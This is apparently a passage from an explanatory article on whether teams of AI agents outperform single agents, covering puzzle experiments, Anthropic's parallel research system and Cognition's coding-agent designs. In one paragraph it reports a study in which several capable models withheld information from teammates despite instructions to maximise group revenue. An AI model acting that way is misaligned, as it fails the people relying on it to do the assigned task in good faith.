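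If the baseline succeeds half the time, reliably detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 390 separate tasks per system, or about 250 if both systems attempt the same tasks. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,570 separate tasks per system, or about 1,000 shared ones.

### When a message can add information

Suppose all the trip planner's agents have read the same request and the same search results. Anything the flight agent works out from that material, the hotel agent could in principle work out too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this formally. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the material that all agents share, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence that only one agent or another has, and *H* the transcript of their discussion. Then

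if I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared material, the discussion can't add anything either. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing evidence can't increase the information in it. Tran and Kiela use the same inequality to argue that an ideal agent with the full context does at least as well as one that reads only messages based on it.

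Real models overlook facts and make mistakes, so a second look at the same material can help. But a second look is extra computation, which a vote or a longer run can also supply.

Communication can add information when agents hold different evidence, for example if only the flight agent has seen the fares. Even then, the agents have to share the right facts and use them correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 puzzles, each with four possible answers. All five agents saw four clues that favoured a wrong answer. Six further clues together favoured the right answer, but each agent saw only two of them.

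| Method | Correct | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote among five agents with partial clues | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers from partial clues | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among five agents with partial clues | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with messages about other puzzles | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | – |

The debate did worse than guessing but better than the votes, because voting among misled agents reinforces the error. The agents revealed all their private clues in only 6% of puzzles. In the first round, 79% of answers were the wrong one favoured by the shared clues, and agents almost never abandoned that answer when all four peers also gave it.

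If the developer can put all the evidence in one prompt, as in the first row, that is clearly the better design. If not, requiring each agent to report its private facts before any agent proposes an answer should help, much as the structured procedure did in MASBench's scheduling tasks.

Stronger models don't necessarily share more information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on a task where helping carried no penalty, with instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing helped those models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that cooperated but were less competent.

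### Parallel research

The best-known report in favour of several agents is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). It describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents that search at the same time. According to the report, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the list among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

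This comparison didn't use equal budgets. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using enough tokens, and ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's analysis. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, but that figure doesn't measure how many more tokens the team used than the single research agent.

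Parallel search still has an advantage over voting, because agents that search for different companies bring back different facts, while agents that answer the same question from the same documents mostly repeat each other. Parallel search also finishes sooner than one agent searching in sequence, which matters when someone is waiting.

### Long material and separate permissions

A team can also read more than fits in one context window. For example, a research task might involve five collections of 400,000 tokens each, which together are twice the size of Claude Fable 5.2's one-million-token window. Five agents could each read one collection and send a short report to a sixth. A single agent could also read the collections one after another and keep notes, so the team mainly saves time. The reports may leave out details that matter only in combination.

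There is less evidence from equal budgets here. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the text that Qwen3-30B read with random words. The single agent still did better when 30% was replaced, but the sequential team did better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long document, the team didn't outperform the single agent. A long context alone is therefore a weak reason to add agents if the material fits in the context window and the model can still find what it needs.

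Separate permissions are a stronger reason to use several agents. A hotel company may let its own agent, but not a traveller's agent, see unsold rooms and unpublished discounts. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, expect many future systems to consist of independently developed agents with different information, privileges and tools. No single agent can have all the information in such a system, so the useful comparison is between several agents and one that works without the hotel's information.

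Having many tools doesn't by itself justify using several agents if one agent is allowed to use them all. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, more tools went with greater coordination overhead, although their decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which had 16 tools.

### Cognition's change of mind about coding

Software is harder to divide than research because the parts have to fit together. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025. An interview from that year, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), compared splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost. Two agents writing parts of the same video game may each make reasonable style choices that don't work together. Yan recommended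 giving sub-agents the full record of earlier work instead of a single message, according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay.

Later evidence supports part of that argument. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) reported that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

By then, Yan had revised the advice. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added a few multi-agent arrangements to Devin. They follow the rule that other agents may contribute ideas and criticism, but only one agent at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three of them:

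- A separate agent reviews the code, and the coding agent responds.
- A small, fast model asks a larger one for help with difficult problems.
- A manager agent delegates parts of the work.

The reviewer starts without the coding agent's history, so it isn't committed to the same assumptions. According to gu-log, a blog that summarised Yan's article, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the summary doesn't compare them with what the coding agent would find by spending the same number of tokens checking its own work.

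Under Cognition's rule, several agents in the trip planner could search for flights and hotels or criticise the itinerary, but only one could make bookings. This would work much like a budget with a single owner.
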